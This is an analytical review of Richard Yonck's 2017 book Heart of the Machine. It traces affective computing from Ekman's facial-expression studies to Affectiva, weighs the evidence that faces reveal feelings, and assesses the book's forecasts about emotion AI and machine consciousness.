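# Richard Yonck's Heart of the Machine (2017): its history of affective computing and its forecasts

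## The book, its author and its argument about emotion

*Heart of the Machine* (2017) is a popular book about affective computing by Richard Yonck, a futurist in Seattle. Affective computing is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that recognise, respond to, imitate or influence human feelings. Yonck argues that emotion will be the next way people and computers interact. The book combines evolutionary history, an account of the field in the mid-2010s, and forecasts that extend to conscious machines.

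Yonck advises businesses, writes and gives talks through a firm called Intelligent Future Consulting, and was for some years the contributing editor for computing and artificial intelligence at *The Futurist* magazine. According to his author page on the technology news site GeekWire, he later wrote a second book on the future of AI, *Future Minds*. In a 2017 interview with GeekWire, Yonck rejected both the idea that the future is unknowable and the idea that there is only one. In his view, futurists deal in possible, probable and preferable futures. A scenario in the book is therefore not always a forecast, which matters to anyone judging its accuracy.

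Arcade Publishing published the book in New York on 7 March 2017, at 312 pages. The paperback of March 2020 added a foreword by Rana el Kaliouby, cofounder of the emotion-recognition company Affectiva, who had a commercial interest in the book's thesis. The paperback's table of contents lists the same eighteen chapters as the first edition, in three parts of six chapters each: "The Road to Affective Computing", "The Rise of Emotional Machines" and "The Future of Artificial Emotional Intelligence".

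Yonck introduces many of the book's discussions with short pieces of fiction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes one, set some decades from now, in his New York Times review, *How we'll end up merging with our technology* (2017). A father at the dinner table shouts that "no daughter of mine is marrying a robot", and his daughter replies that her fiancé is a cybernetic person with equal rights. Yonck's article for American Mensa, *Building Our Emotionally Intelligent Future*, which appeared around the book's release, also opens with fiction, in which an android named Alexa Prime hosts *The Tonight Show*.

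### Four abilities under one name

Talk of "emotional machines" runs together four abilities that are worth keeping apart.

- **Recognising** an emotion means inferring it from evidence such as a facial expression, a tone of voice or skin conductance (the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating).
- **Responding** means acting on that inference. The publisher's example is a commercial that changes with the customer's expression.
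- **Imitating** means producing the outward signs of a feeling, as a social robot does when it smiles. A social robot is one built to interact with people through speech, gesture and apparent emotion.
- **Having** an emotion means that the machine actually feels something.

A market research program can recognise boredom without responding to it, and a doll with a recorded giggle can imitate delight without recognising any emotion. Progress on one ability is therefore weak evidence of progress on another, and none of the first three abilities is evidence of the fourth.

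Descriptions of the book do not always distinguish between imitating emotions and having them. The publisher promises computers that "recognize, respond to, and even replicate emotions", where "replicate" could mean either. Library Journal's review of *Heart of the Machine* defines affective computing as technology that can "read, interpret, replicate, and experience emotions". Yonck is more careful in the American Mensa article, where he writes that a system may have some degree of emotional awareness and still be unable to experience feelings, which might require higher levels of consciousness. Rosalind Picard, the MIT engineer who named the field in 1995, made a similar distinction at the start. In a passage quoted in Mewburn Ellis' *When AI met EQ*, she denied proposing "the business of building 'emotional computers'".

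### The argument in four steps

Put together from the American Mensa article and the publisher's summary, the central argument runs like this:

1. Emotion was a form of communication before language existed, and people still meet much of the world through it first.
2. Emotion directs attention, assigns value to things and shapes decisions.
3. Computer interfaces have moved towards the ways in which people naturally communicate, most recently touch, gesture and voice.
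4. So emotion comes next.

Step 1 is a claim about prehistory, step 2 about how minds work now, and step 3 about the history of computing. Only step 4 is a prediction. Yonck adds a second, more tentative prediction that emotion, "or an analog thereof", could be critical to higher forms of machine intelligence and to machine consciousness. He calls this topic highly speculative.

Step 3 is true enough, but it supports step 4 less than it seems to. Users touch a screen, wave at a sensor or speak to a phone on purpose, but their facial expressions are often involuntary. Yonck reports that market researchers prized the technology because it could detect fleeting feelings that test subjects themselves might not be aware of. The trend in interfaces shows that people like convenience, but not that they want, or will tolerate, machines that detect feelings they did not choose to reveal. Yonck does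 see the danger, and lists privacy, autonomy and free will among the things at risk.

One of the studies Yonck cites in support has a similar gap. Pupils with a physical robot tutor scored better on tests than pupils who had a software voice, an on-screen avatar or no tutor. As Yonck describes it, though, the study varied whether the tutor had a body, not whether it could read or show emotion.

### Emotion and the first stone tools

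Step 1 rests on an ambitious claim about prehistory. In Kurzweil's summary, early hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) passed on the complex skill of making stone tools for over three million years, and for most of that time they had no language. Yonck proposes that they passed it on through emotional expression, which kept the skill alive and allowed technology to become established. Kurzweil thought the case was strong.

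The broader idea also appears in scholarly work. According to Stanford University Press' summary of *On the Origins of Human Emotions*, the sociologist Jonathan Turner argues that hominins communicated their emotional dispositions through body language long before they spoke, and that this prepared the brain for speech. That thesis does not depend on tools. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *Bringing emotional cognition to deep time*, ties changes in hominin emotion to shared child care. Emotional communication could therefore be very old and still have had little to do with toolmaking.

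*The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) supports Yonck's dates, with a qualification. It puts the oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, at about 3.3 million years old. The Oldowan, a tradition of striking sharp flakes from a stone core, begins about 2.9 million years ago, and the Acheulean, with its shaped hand-axes, about 1.8 million years ago. But language may have been a prerequisite for the Acheulean. If so, the period without language that emotion has to explain lasts about 1.5 million years, roughly half of what Yonck's argument supposes.

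The nearest thing to an experimental test came out two years before the book. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015), Morgan, Uomini and colleagues had 184 students at the University of St Andrews learn to strike Oldowan-style flakes from flint under one of five conditions. Each condition had six chains of learners, four of up to five people and two of up to ten. A trained experimenter tutored the first person in each chain, who had five minutes to learn, took a test and then tutored the next person. The test was to make as many good flakes as possible from one core. Pay depended on the participant's own performance and, in the three teaching conditions, on their pupil's.

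The table gives Morgan and colleagues' central estimates for the first learner in a chain. "Usable" means that a flake could have been used for cutting.

| Condition | What the learner had | Total flake quality | Usable flakes | Share of flakes usable | Chance of a usable flake per blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's finished flakes only | 13.0 | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
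| Imitation/emulation | Also a view of the tutor at work | 15.7 | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | Also a tutor who could slow down, turn for a clear view and adjust the learner's grip | 15.4 | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestural teaching | Also any gesture, but no vocal sounds | 19.8 | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | Also speech | 23.6 | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

Teaching brought a clear gain over studying the finished flakes (reverse engineering), and verbal teaching brought the largest. Watching a tutor brought no clear gain. The estimates are considerably uncertain. For total quality, the 95 per cent interval runs from 9.2 to 17.9 for reverse engineering and from 17.0 to 31.9 for verbal teaching. The advantage also faded along the chain of learners, and by the fifth person the conditions looked much alike. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to the five-minute lessons, which are very short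 for a skill that takes years to master.

This supports the first half of Yonck's claim. If watching alone is a poor way to learn, a richer channel between teacher and pupil would have been useful, and the gestural condition shows that a wordless one can work. A teacher who scowls at a bad strike is giving negative reinforcement, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that simple positive or negative reinforcement, or pointing the learner to the right spot, works much better than observation alone.

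But none of the five conditions isolated emotion. Gestural teaching combined any approving nod with pointing and mime, and it banned vocal sounds, which ruled out the groans and laughs that would presumably have been half of an emotional repertoire. Basic teaching raised the share of usable flakes from 58 to 72 per cent with no gestures allowed. A proper test would let tutors only show pleasure and displeasure. The learners were also modern adults, who had grown up with language and whose brains differ from those of the hominins in question.

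Later experiments point to different conclusions. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech without gesture, which the St Andrews team had not done, and found it less effective than gesture alone for teaching toolmaking. This supports theories that toolmaking was taught without words, though the teaching again relied on gesture rather than emotion.

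*Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) poses the more serious problem. Knapping means shaping stone by striking it. In the experiment, 28 people, tested one at a time, were given a granite block, a cobble, a glass hemisphere and a box that would open if they cut a rope. Nobody showed them what to do. All 25 who knew no knapping technique discovered at least one within the four-hour session, and 22 of them made and used a cutting tool without help. Most of the 25 had seen stone tools before, and all had spent their lives around sharp objects, so the result does not apply directly to a hominin with a much smaller brain. Still, if individuals could reinvent the technique, emotional expression is not needed to explain how it survived for millions of years.

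A more limited version of Yonck's idea might still hold despite this. In *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025) distinguish learning how to do something from learning what to use, where to find it and what to avoid. They think there is only weak evidence that early toolmakers copied know-how, but they readily allow for the other kinds of social learning. For example, hominins may have learned what not to eat by seeing disgust on another's face. Emotion is well suited to telling others that something is good or bad, but much less suited to conveying the angle at which to strike a core.

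### Damasio's hypothesis and the gambling task

The prediction that computers will attend to their users' feelings requires step 2 to establish only that feelings influence people, which hardly anybody disputes. The further prediction, that machines may need something like emotion to become more intelligent, requires the stronger claim that good decisions depend on emotion.

An influential argument for that dependence is the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which the New York Journal of Books' review notes that *Heart of the Machine* refers to. As *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) explains the hypothesis, the outcomes of past choices leave emotional reactions that return when a similar choice comes up. Before reasoning begins, these reactions mark each option as good or bad, and only those marked good are then considered. Either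 seeing or remembering a snake can set off such a reaction.

The main evidence comes from a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks without knowing how they pay. According to *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, decks A and B offer larger wins but lose $250 on average over ten cards, while C and D offer smaller wins and gain $250. Healthy players gradually shift to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, tend not to. In the original studies, healthy players' skin conductance rose just before they drew from a bad deck, but the patients' did not. Damasio's group interpreted that rise as a sign of the somatic marker.

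The main objection is that players may work out which decks are bad. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, recorded skin conductance and asked players every ten draws what they knew about the decks. According to *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, the players did well and began to show partial knowledge around the twentieth draw, but their skin conductance before a draw never distinguished good decks from bad. Skin conductance also indicates arousal, not which emotion a person feels. Because the bad decks also involve the larger sums, sweating before a draw might reflect the stakes.

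Pooled studies of healthy players give weak support to the idea that bodily signals guide choice. Simonovic and colleagues found a correlation of .22 across fifteen studies between skin conductance before a draw and success at the game, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in success. The difference in skin conductance between good and bad decks, across eight studies, was smaller (r = .10), and they warn that journals' preference for positive results has probably inflated the findings. The patients remain the best evidence that damage to this part of the brain impairs choice under uncertainty, but it is much less clear whether it does so by blocking bodily signals.

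Even if Damasio were proved entirely right, his theory would be about creatures with bodies. Yonck quotes Picard as saying that computers need a "weighting function that tells them some things matter more than others". That seems right, but a weighting function can be a column of numbers. A short program that kept a running average of what each deck had paid would learn to avoid A and B, and nobody would think it felt anything about them.

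## From facial expression research to Affectiva, 1960s to 2017

In his American Mensa article, Yonck begins the history of affective computing with Rosalind Picard in the mid-1990s. He mentions the older science in only one phrase, saying that early companies concentrated on faces partly because of "the widespread commonality of human facial expression". That claim rests on three decades of psychology and was still disputed when he wrote. According to The New Yorker's *We Know How You Feel*, every company in the field relied on the work of one psychologist, Paul Ekman.

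### Ekman's cross-cultural studies

In the 1960s Ekman showed photographs of faces to people in several countries and asked them to choose the emotion word that fitted each one. Carroll Izard was running similar studies. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins advised both men without telling either about the other. Ekman (1993) remembered this as an unwelcome surprise, though it gave the field two independent sets of results. Both men found high agreement across literate cultures in East and West. Izard found that for most emotions, people agreed even when they described the faces in their own words.

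But people in Tokyo and New York might have learned the same expressions from the same films. To rule that out, Ekman studied the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had little exposure to other cultures. The table gives the percentage of people in his 1969 study who chose the expected emotion, as reported in the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*.

| Face shown | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore, answering in Pidgin | Fore, answering in Fore | Sadong, Borneo |
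|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 | 44 | (26 chose sadness) |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 | (56 chose anger) | 52 |

Someone guessing among six words would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The Fore did better than that on nearly every face, but except on happiness they were right much less often than the Americans. Those who answered in their own language mostly called the sad face angry.

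In 1971 Ekman and Wallace Friesen replaced the word list with stories. According to Pacific University's *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique*, a member of the South Fore read out each story while the researcher recording the answers looked away to avoid giving hints. Adults chose among three photographs and children between two. The adults picked the right face for happiness 86 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the alternatives, and for anger 82 to 87 per cent. For fear, they were right 64 to 87 per cent of the time, but only 28 to 52 per cent when one of the other photographs showed surprise, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

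The design made the task easier than it sounds. The stories for four of the six emotions named the feeling, as in "he is angry, about to fight", and anyone unsure could work by elimination. Still, other evidence supported the finding. Ekman asked New Guineans to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and American viewers recognised the expressions with high accuracy, as Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues recount in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026). A 1987 study across ten cultures found 60 to 98 per cent agreement for every emotion.

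This is good evidence that people in many places associate similar facial expressions with similar emotions, but much weaker evidence about what a frightened person's face does. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) that researchers have long confused how people produce expressions with how accurately observers interpret them. A machine can reliably detect feelings from faces only if people's expressions match what they feel and the machine interprets those expressions accurately.

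### A code for facial movement

Ekman and Friesen's Facial Action Coding System (FACS), published in 1978, describes any facial movement as a combination of numbered action units. Each unit is the visible effect of a muscle or group of muscles. Unit 1, for instance, is a raised inner brow, and unit 4 is a lowered brow. In *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing*, Cohn and De la Torre (2014) count 33 to 44 units, depending on the version.

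Suppose a woman smiles at a joke. A trained coder who steps through the video sees the corners of her lips rise (unit 12), her cheeks rise and wrinkles appear at the outer corners of her eyes (unit 6). The coder records 6 + 12, which completes the FACS coding. Reading that code as joy is an interpretation. Psychologists call this combination a Duchenne smile and have traditionally taken it as the sign of a felt smile rather than a polite one, which involves only the mouth.

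FACS contains no emotion labels. Ekman and others proposed the links between action units and emotions separately, and those links can be wrong even if every action unit is identified correctly. In a chapter published three years before Yonck's book, Cohn and De la Torre, specialists in automated face analysis, warn against assuming one-to-one correspondences between expression and emotion. They point out that the same cheek-raising smile conveys embarrassment when the person lowers their head and turns it aside.

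### Picard and emotion as a signal

Picard was an electrical engineer who had little wish to study emotion. Yonck, who spoke to her, writes that her artificial intelligence systems kept failing in conditions outside the expected range, and that she concluded they could not determine where to direct their attention. When she read about attention and memory in the brain, she kept finding emotion involved. Computers "didn't actually have any feelings about anything mattering", she told him, and so needed the weighting function described earlier. She set out the idea in an internal MIT paper in 1995 and in a book in 1997, both called *Affective Computing*, and went on to lead a research group of that name at the MIT Media Lab.

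Picard has told the story differently elsewhere. In Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), she traced her interest to reading about synaesthesia, in which one sense sets off another. The research pointed to the limbic system, a part of the brain she associated with memory, attention and emotion. The two accounts are compatible, since she described the turning point as a series of things. She told ACM ByteCast (2024) that she chose the word "affective" because she feared that "emotion" would ruin her career. "Affective" also let her include interest, boredom, frustration and similar states, which matter a good deal to software designers but were then missing from theorists' lists of emotions.

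She began with signals that a sensor stuck to the body could pick up, chiefly skin conductance, heart rate and muscle tension. The early wearable computers weighed about 50 pounds. These signals are hard to interpret alone. Skin conductance rises before a big speech, at the sight of someone attractive and during exercise. A faster heartbeat may mean a threatening stranger is approaching or only that the wearer has started to walk faster, so the equipment also recorded the surroundings. Yonck adds that her group studied how emotion changes the voice and developed ways for computers to read facial expressions.

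Yonck writes that the methods let computers "read emotions directly from our expressions, with high accuracy", which is a stronger claim than Picard made. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) denied that computers could recognise or measure emotional states directly. She thought they could only infer them, partly by reasoning about the person's situation, and that no single signal could be trusted. Her standard of success was for a computer to do about as well as another person, which is better than chance but not perfect. She also did not depend on Ekman's theory. She described the existence of basic emotions as disputed, and thought the choice between categories such as anger and scales such as calm to excited should depend on the application.

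While Picard's group worked mainly on recognizing emotion, Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, built a machine that imitated it. Her robot Kismet, from the late 1990s, was a metal head with large eyes and movable eyebrows, ears and lips. It used internal variables to select its expressions and responded to a person's tone of voice, for example by looking downcast when scolded. Kismet showed that people would treat a machine with a few moving features as a social partner. This effect is central to social robots because, as Yonck notes, a display of emotion can change the feelings of the person who sees it.

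### Affectiva's route from autism to advertising

Rana el Kaliouby read Picard's book as a student in Egypt and went on to a doctorate at Cambridge. According to Hackford's *Reading Your Face* (2020), the two women met in 2004 and applied for a grant to work together. The US National Science Foundation at first rejected the application as "too ambitious", but they built the system anyway, to help autistic people read others' emotions. Companies became interested, and the head of the Media Lab encouraged them to start a business. They founded Affectiva in 2009, or in 2010 according to Hackford.

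Market research and advertising attracted investors, and Procter & Gamble became an important early customer. Another reason for the move, Picard told Sigma Xi, was that better software needed far more examples of natural expressions than her group could afford to collect, and advertisers would pay for people to watch commercials in front of a webcam. Viewers could choose whether to share their recordings. Picard stopped working for the company in 2013 to concentrate on hardware, while el Kaliouby continued with the software.

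A system of this kind takes roughly seven steps to turn a video frame into an assessment of an advertisement. The first five follow Cohn and De la Torre's general description of automated face analysis.

1. The software searches the frame for a face.
2. It locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the outlines of the features, and tracks them from frame to frame.
3. It shifts, turns and scales the face to a standard position, so that a tilted head does not look like a change of expression.
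4. It measures shape and skin texture. Shape alone is not enough: action units 6 and 7 both narrow the eye, but only 6 wrinkles the skin beside it.
5. A classifier, trained on videos that people have already coded, decides which action units are present.
6. The software converts combinations of units into emotion scores. In Affectiva's engine a smile raises the score for joy, while a raised or furrowed brow lowers it, according to *Empathic Behavior and Behavioral Synchrony During Video Conversations* (2025).
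7. An analyst pools the scores of many viewers at each moment of the advertisement, to see whether a joke raised smiles or a scene fell flat.

The scores at step 6 run from 0 to 100. *Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations* (2026), which used the engine, explains that they give the model's confidence that a particular expression is visible. A joy score of 90 therefore does not mean that the viewer is very happy, or even happy.

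Yonck reported in 2017 that Affectiva claimed to have evaluated more than 20,000 advertisements and similar media, analysed some 5 million faces and gathered over 40 billion "emotion data points". That is about 8,000 points per face, so the points are presumably frame-by-frame measurements rather than separate emotional events. He expected accuracy to rise as the data grew. That is reasonable for step 5, because more varied faces should help a classifier to detect a raised cheek. More data helps much less with step 6, because extra recordings of smiles don't help determine which people were amused unless someone also finds out what they felt.

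### Whether a face reveals a feeling

Two years after the book came out, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed that link at length. Its five authors included a computer scientist who develops facial coding software. The review concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

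They set four conditions for inferring anger from a scowl. Angry people must scowl often (reliability), and people who are not angry must rarely scowl (specificity). The pattern must hold across studies and populations. Finally, independent evidence must confirm that the person is angry. For the first two conditions, they counted rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak.

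In a typical experiment on emotional expression, volunteers watch a film clip or see a picture chosen to arouse an emotion and report what they feel, and researchers code their facial movements. The largest pooled analysis covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent for single emotions. Barrett put the figure for scowling in anger at about 25 per cent. Angry people also cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. How often people scowl when they are not angry is largely unknown, because most studies do not report it.

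That missing number matters a great deal for a machine that has to infer a feeling from a scowl. In an invented example, a viewer is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those 100. In the other 1,900 moments she scowls 5 per cent of the time, from concentration or bright light, which makes 95 scowls. Software that detects all 120 scowls without error and labels them "anger" will be right 25 times, or about one time in five. It will also miss 75 of her 100 angry moments, and better cameras and classifiers would not change either result.

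The felt smile has the same weakness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other showed the 6 + 12 smile. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported feeling.

Real software makes mistakes at the earlier steps too. Barrett and colleagues found that automated coding matched human FACS coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed, frontal faces. In a 2017 contest on less controlled images, accuracy was below 83 per cent. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026) reports that the research package iMotions mistook eyebrow shape or make-up for sadness, and naturally large eyes for fear. Engineers may be able to fix such errors, but recognising that a scowl comes from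 concentration takes information from outside the face. Barrett illustrates this in *Context Reconsidered* with a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression takes on a new meaning once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister Venus.

### The reply, and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Defenders of the basic emotions view, which holds that a few emotions have facial expressions shared by all cultures, think critics attack a cruder theory than theirs. After an earlier newspaper article by Barrett, the psychologist Dacher Keltner accused her of seeking to undermine the science of universal expressions. In the modern version of the theory, each emotion has a typical expression around which people vary. People may also hide or exaggerate what they feel because their culture expects it. Keltner and others now propose more than 20 expressions that combine the face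 with other signals, such as the voice and posture. Keltner has also written that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion.

This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to help a company that reads emotions from webcam video. If people mask their feelings, the camera records only what they choose to show, and if the expression includes voice and posture, a close-up of the face leaves much of it out. The two sides are closer on whether a face alone is enough to identify an emotion than the tone of the argument suggests.

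Recent evidence supports the defenders on culture. Gallant and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of how people in different cultures produce expressions, and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely universal while posed ones vary more. For example, athletes from many countries looked much alike in the first moments after winning or losing, then adjusted their faces to local norms. Fourteen of the studies found some cultural difference, often in how strong or frequent the expressions were. One, which recorded 740,984 adults watching commercials in twelve countries, found more brow-furrowing in individualist cultures, so an advertiser who compares raw scores between countries may be measuring norms about showing emotion rather than differences in feeling. The review does not settle Barrett's point, because people everywhere could share an expression for anger and still use it only a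 quarter of the time.

A more direct test came out in September 2026. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 young Dutch speakers to recall occasions when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, and filmed them alone in a room as they told the stories. The participants then chose the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. Software coded 3,541 clips for 25 action units. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight emotions, including elation. Nine others did not significantly involve smiling; interest, for example, went with a turn of the head, and determination with a raised chin. The remaining five, including admiration, had no specific facial action.

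The negative results are more striking because participants picked their own most expressive moments, which made the method more likely to find expressions. The results also matter for advertising, since a score based on smiles would miss a viewer's interest in the product or admiration for it, which advertisers presumably want to know about.

Software does better at the simpler task of telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) found that the program FaceReader's estimates of pleasantness correlated with people's own reports at .46 in one group and .87 in another, but its estimates of arousal did not correlate significantly in either. Even pleasantness is not always easy to read. An earlier validation of Affectiva's engine, cited in *Emotional engagement and perceived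 empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (2025), found 73 per cent accuracy on pictures of textbook expressions and 55 per cent on video of moving faces.

Labelling has since improved a great deal. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process images and text together score above the level of expert agreement on fine-grained facial emotion. They may already meet Picard's 1997 standard of recognising emotion as well as another person does. But experts can agree about a face and all be wrong about the feeling, and a model trained or tested on their labels can make the same mistake.

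## What the book forecast and how reviewers received it in 2017

Yonck's forecasts assume that machines will keep getting better at reading feelings, which the evidence on facial expressions makes less certain than he supposed. He stated some forecasts much more firmly than others. Reviewers and the publisher describe the book's most distant forecasts, while most of the dates come from shorter pieces of the same period. These include the American Mensa article and *Future Reflections on the Developing Emotion Economy*, a guest post for Affectiva's blog in which Yonck looked one or two decades ahead. He also gave an interview for *Empathy*, an article from the business software company SAP. It first appeared in January 2017, but SAP later added figures from 2019, so the "two to five years" he mentions there could run from 2017 or from the update.

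| Forecast | Date or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The affective computing market grows from $9.3 billion to $42.5 billion | 2015 to the end of 2020 | American Mensa |
| Digital assistants show more emotional awareness, and office and accounting software follows | Two to five years for the assistants | SAP |
| Investment falls in an "emotion AI winter" | If expectations get too far ahead of reality | Yonck, Affectiva blog |
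| Emotion AI advances far beyond the "rudimentary" systems of 2017 | One or two decades | Yonck, Affectiva blog |
| Computers read body language through clothing | When fabrics contain enough sensors | Yonck, Affectiva blog |
| Use grows rapidly in elder care, education and the military | The next few decades | American Mensa |
| A woman plans to marry a robot | A few decades ahead, in a fictional scene | Kurzweil |
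| Machines become conscious | No date; "highly speculative" | American Mensa |
| People merge with superintelligent AI | No date | Kurzweil |

### The emotion economy

Yonck's "emotion economy" is a market of emotionally aware devices, software and services that build on one another. The phrase was already in use. YPulse's *Trend Forecast The Emotion Economy* (2014) applied it to products such as Olive, a $150 device that tracked stress and suggested ways to calm down, though YPulse conceded that wearables were far from mainstream. *The future of machines with feelings*, in Maclean's, linked the phrase to el Kaliouby and mentioned a patent filing for a cash machine that would gauge whether a customer was relaxed enough to be receptive to advertising.

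Yonck also described how such a market might grow, based on the history of the microchip. In the 1960s Gordon Moore observed that the density of transistors on his company's chips was doubling regularly. Before people could have long-range weather forecasts or instant access to the world's knowledge, engineers also had to keep shrinking the circuits, designers had to build computers around them, and the industry had to agree on standards. Yonck expected emotion AI to need similar layers of development, some of them from other fields such as wearable computing. He thought companies like Affectiva would help by opening their software to outside developers, who might find uses nobody had planned.

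This sensibly explains why useful technology often arrives late, but the comparison makes progress in emotion AI look easier to measure than it is. Anyone with the right instruments can check whether a chip holds more transistors than last year's, but checking whether software has become better at detecting joy is much harder, because it requires first establishing who felt joy.

The market figures came from a 2015 report by the research firm MarketsandMarkets, which forecast that the market would grow to about 4.6 times its size in five years, or by roughly 35 per cent a year. Yonck's American Mensa article adds that several other reports agreed, but does not explain what the firm counted as affective computing. It is unclear, for example, whether a car with a camera that detects drowsy drivers would count in full, in part or not at all. At the growth rate forecast in 2015, the market would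 have reached about $31 billion in 2019. The updated SAP article cites a newer estimate from the same firm of $22.2 billion for 2019, more than a quarter lower, and a forecast of $90 billion by 2024.

The forecast about digital assistants has a date, but there is no clear way to test it. According to SAP, most assistants already analysed the sentiment of text, so almost any improvement would count as "increasing emotional awareness". Yonck was more specific about customer service, where he thought a chatbot should do as a human operator would and follow one script with a customer who wants a problem solved and another with one who simply likes to rant. He also mentioned systems already in development, including software that tracks drivers' attention and software that monitors mood changes during clinical drug trials. He said these systems worked best under controlled conditions and still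 had trouble with noise, poor lighting and odd camera angles.

### Clothing, care and crime

Yonck's forecast about clothing is his most technically detailed. In 2017, reading posture and gait was still very hard outside the laboratory. With enough sensors woven into a garment, software could work out the relative positions of the wearer's body parts. A convolutional neural network, a kind of program widely used to recognise patterns in images, would then compare the result with profiles of people in general and of the wearer. The network could run on a phone or as an online service.

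The personal profile is the best part of the idea. A program with a record of how one person usually moves or scowls could avoid some of the mistakes of applying an average to everybody.

Yonck imagined the same approach across a whole town. Linked cameras and sensors could read people's expressions, gestures, posture and heart rate, and machines could eventually understand nonverbal communication as well as people do, or better. He left privacy "aside for the moment".

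His forecasts for particular professions are less technical. Japan has many old people relative to its workforce, and its government had invested heavily in social robots that could do physical work in hospitals, help with physiotherapy and keep lonely people company. Yonck reported that most researchers expected emotional awareness to make such robots more useful and more widely adopted. That seems likely for companion robots, but a robot that carries laundry mainly needs strength and balance. He forecast faster learning, better memory formation and earlier detection of autism in education. The military was exploring ways to treat and prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and substance abuse.

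He added that police and intelligence agencies were looking for ways to detect criminal intent as early as possible. False alarms would be a far worse problem here than with the scowling viewer, who was angry in one moment out of twenty. Far fewer than one passer-by in twenty is about to commit a crime, so even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people.

According to Kurzweil's summary, Yonck also argues that every communication technology from the first books to virtual reality has had significant sexual applications, and that emotional technology will likewise enhance sensual experience. His oddest forecast, in the Affectiva post, assumes that emotions come in units. He suggests that people may one day record "discrete units of emotion" and share them as popular entertainment.

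### Marriage, consciousness and merging

The book's scene about marriage to a robot resembles an older forecast. In Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot*, the artificial intelligence researcher David Levy expected people to marry robots by the middle of the century. Levy thought a convincing imitation of love would be enough, because a robot that "claims to love you and acts like it loves you" could be better than loneliness. Yonck's scene also assumes equal rights for the robot fiancé, which would require large changes in law and morals as well as in robotics, so the kind of marriage Levy expected would not fulfil Yonck's scenario.

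Yonck thinks intelligent machines may need emotion, for reasons that go back to Picard's failing programs. If emotion directs attention in humans, a machine that copes well with the unexpected might need emotion too, or something that does the same job. Yonck also argues by analogy that emotion could be crucial in the development of machines because it was crucial in early human evolution. The analogy is weak because evolution had to build human intelligence on an older emotional brain, while engineers don't have to start from one.

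His position can also look circular. He suggests that machines may need emotion to become conscious, but also that they may need higher levels of consciousness before they can experience feelings. The words "or an analog thereof" allow a non-circular reading, in which a machine begins with something that works like emotion but involves no feeling, later becomes conscious, and only then has feelings of its own. But a simple running average of wins and losses might qualify as the first stage, and Yonck does not explain how a system would get from there to consciousness. He expects consciousness to lead eventually to self-awareness and to theory of mind, the ability to model one's own mind and the minds of others. He answers "Perhaps" to the question of whether artificial emotional intelligence will set off machine consciousness. In the SAP interview he said that machines able to experience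 emotion were "still a long way off".

According to Kurzweil, Yonck concludes that people will merge with their technology, as they have been doing for a long time. Yonck also argues that merging with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans) is the best strategy for a good outcome, and that it requires technology that understands and masters human emotion. He replies "This is what we do" to anyone who thinks this is playing God.

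"Merging" has a broad meaning here. Yonck told GeekWire that he could work wherever he was able to connect his mind with "that massive exocortex called the internet". If using the internet counts, the merger has already happened and the forecast cannot be wrong. But merging as a strategy for living with superintelligence would require a much closer union. Long experience with tools and phones is little evidence of whether that is possible, or whether the human half would keep any say in what the combination did. Yonck may have had doubts too. In the book's last paragraph, as quoted in a reader's review on the shopping site Desertcart, he writes that life could continue for billions of years and adds, "if we're lucky, we'll be along for the ride."

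### The warnings

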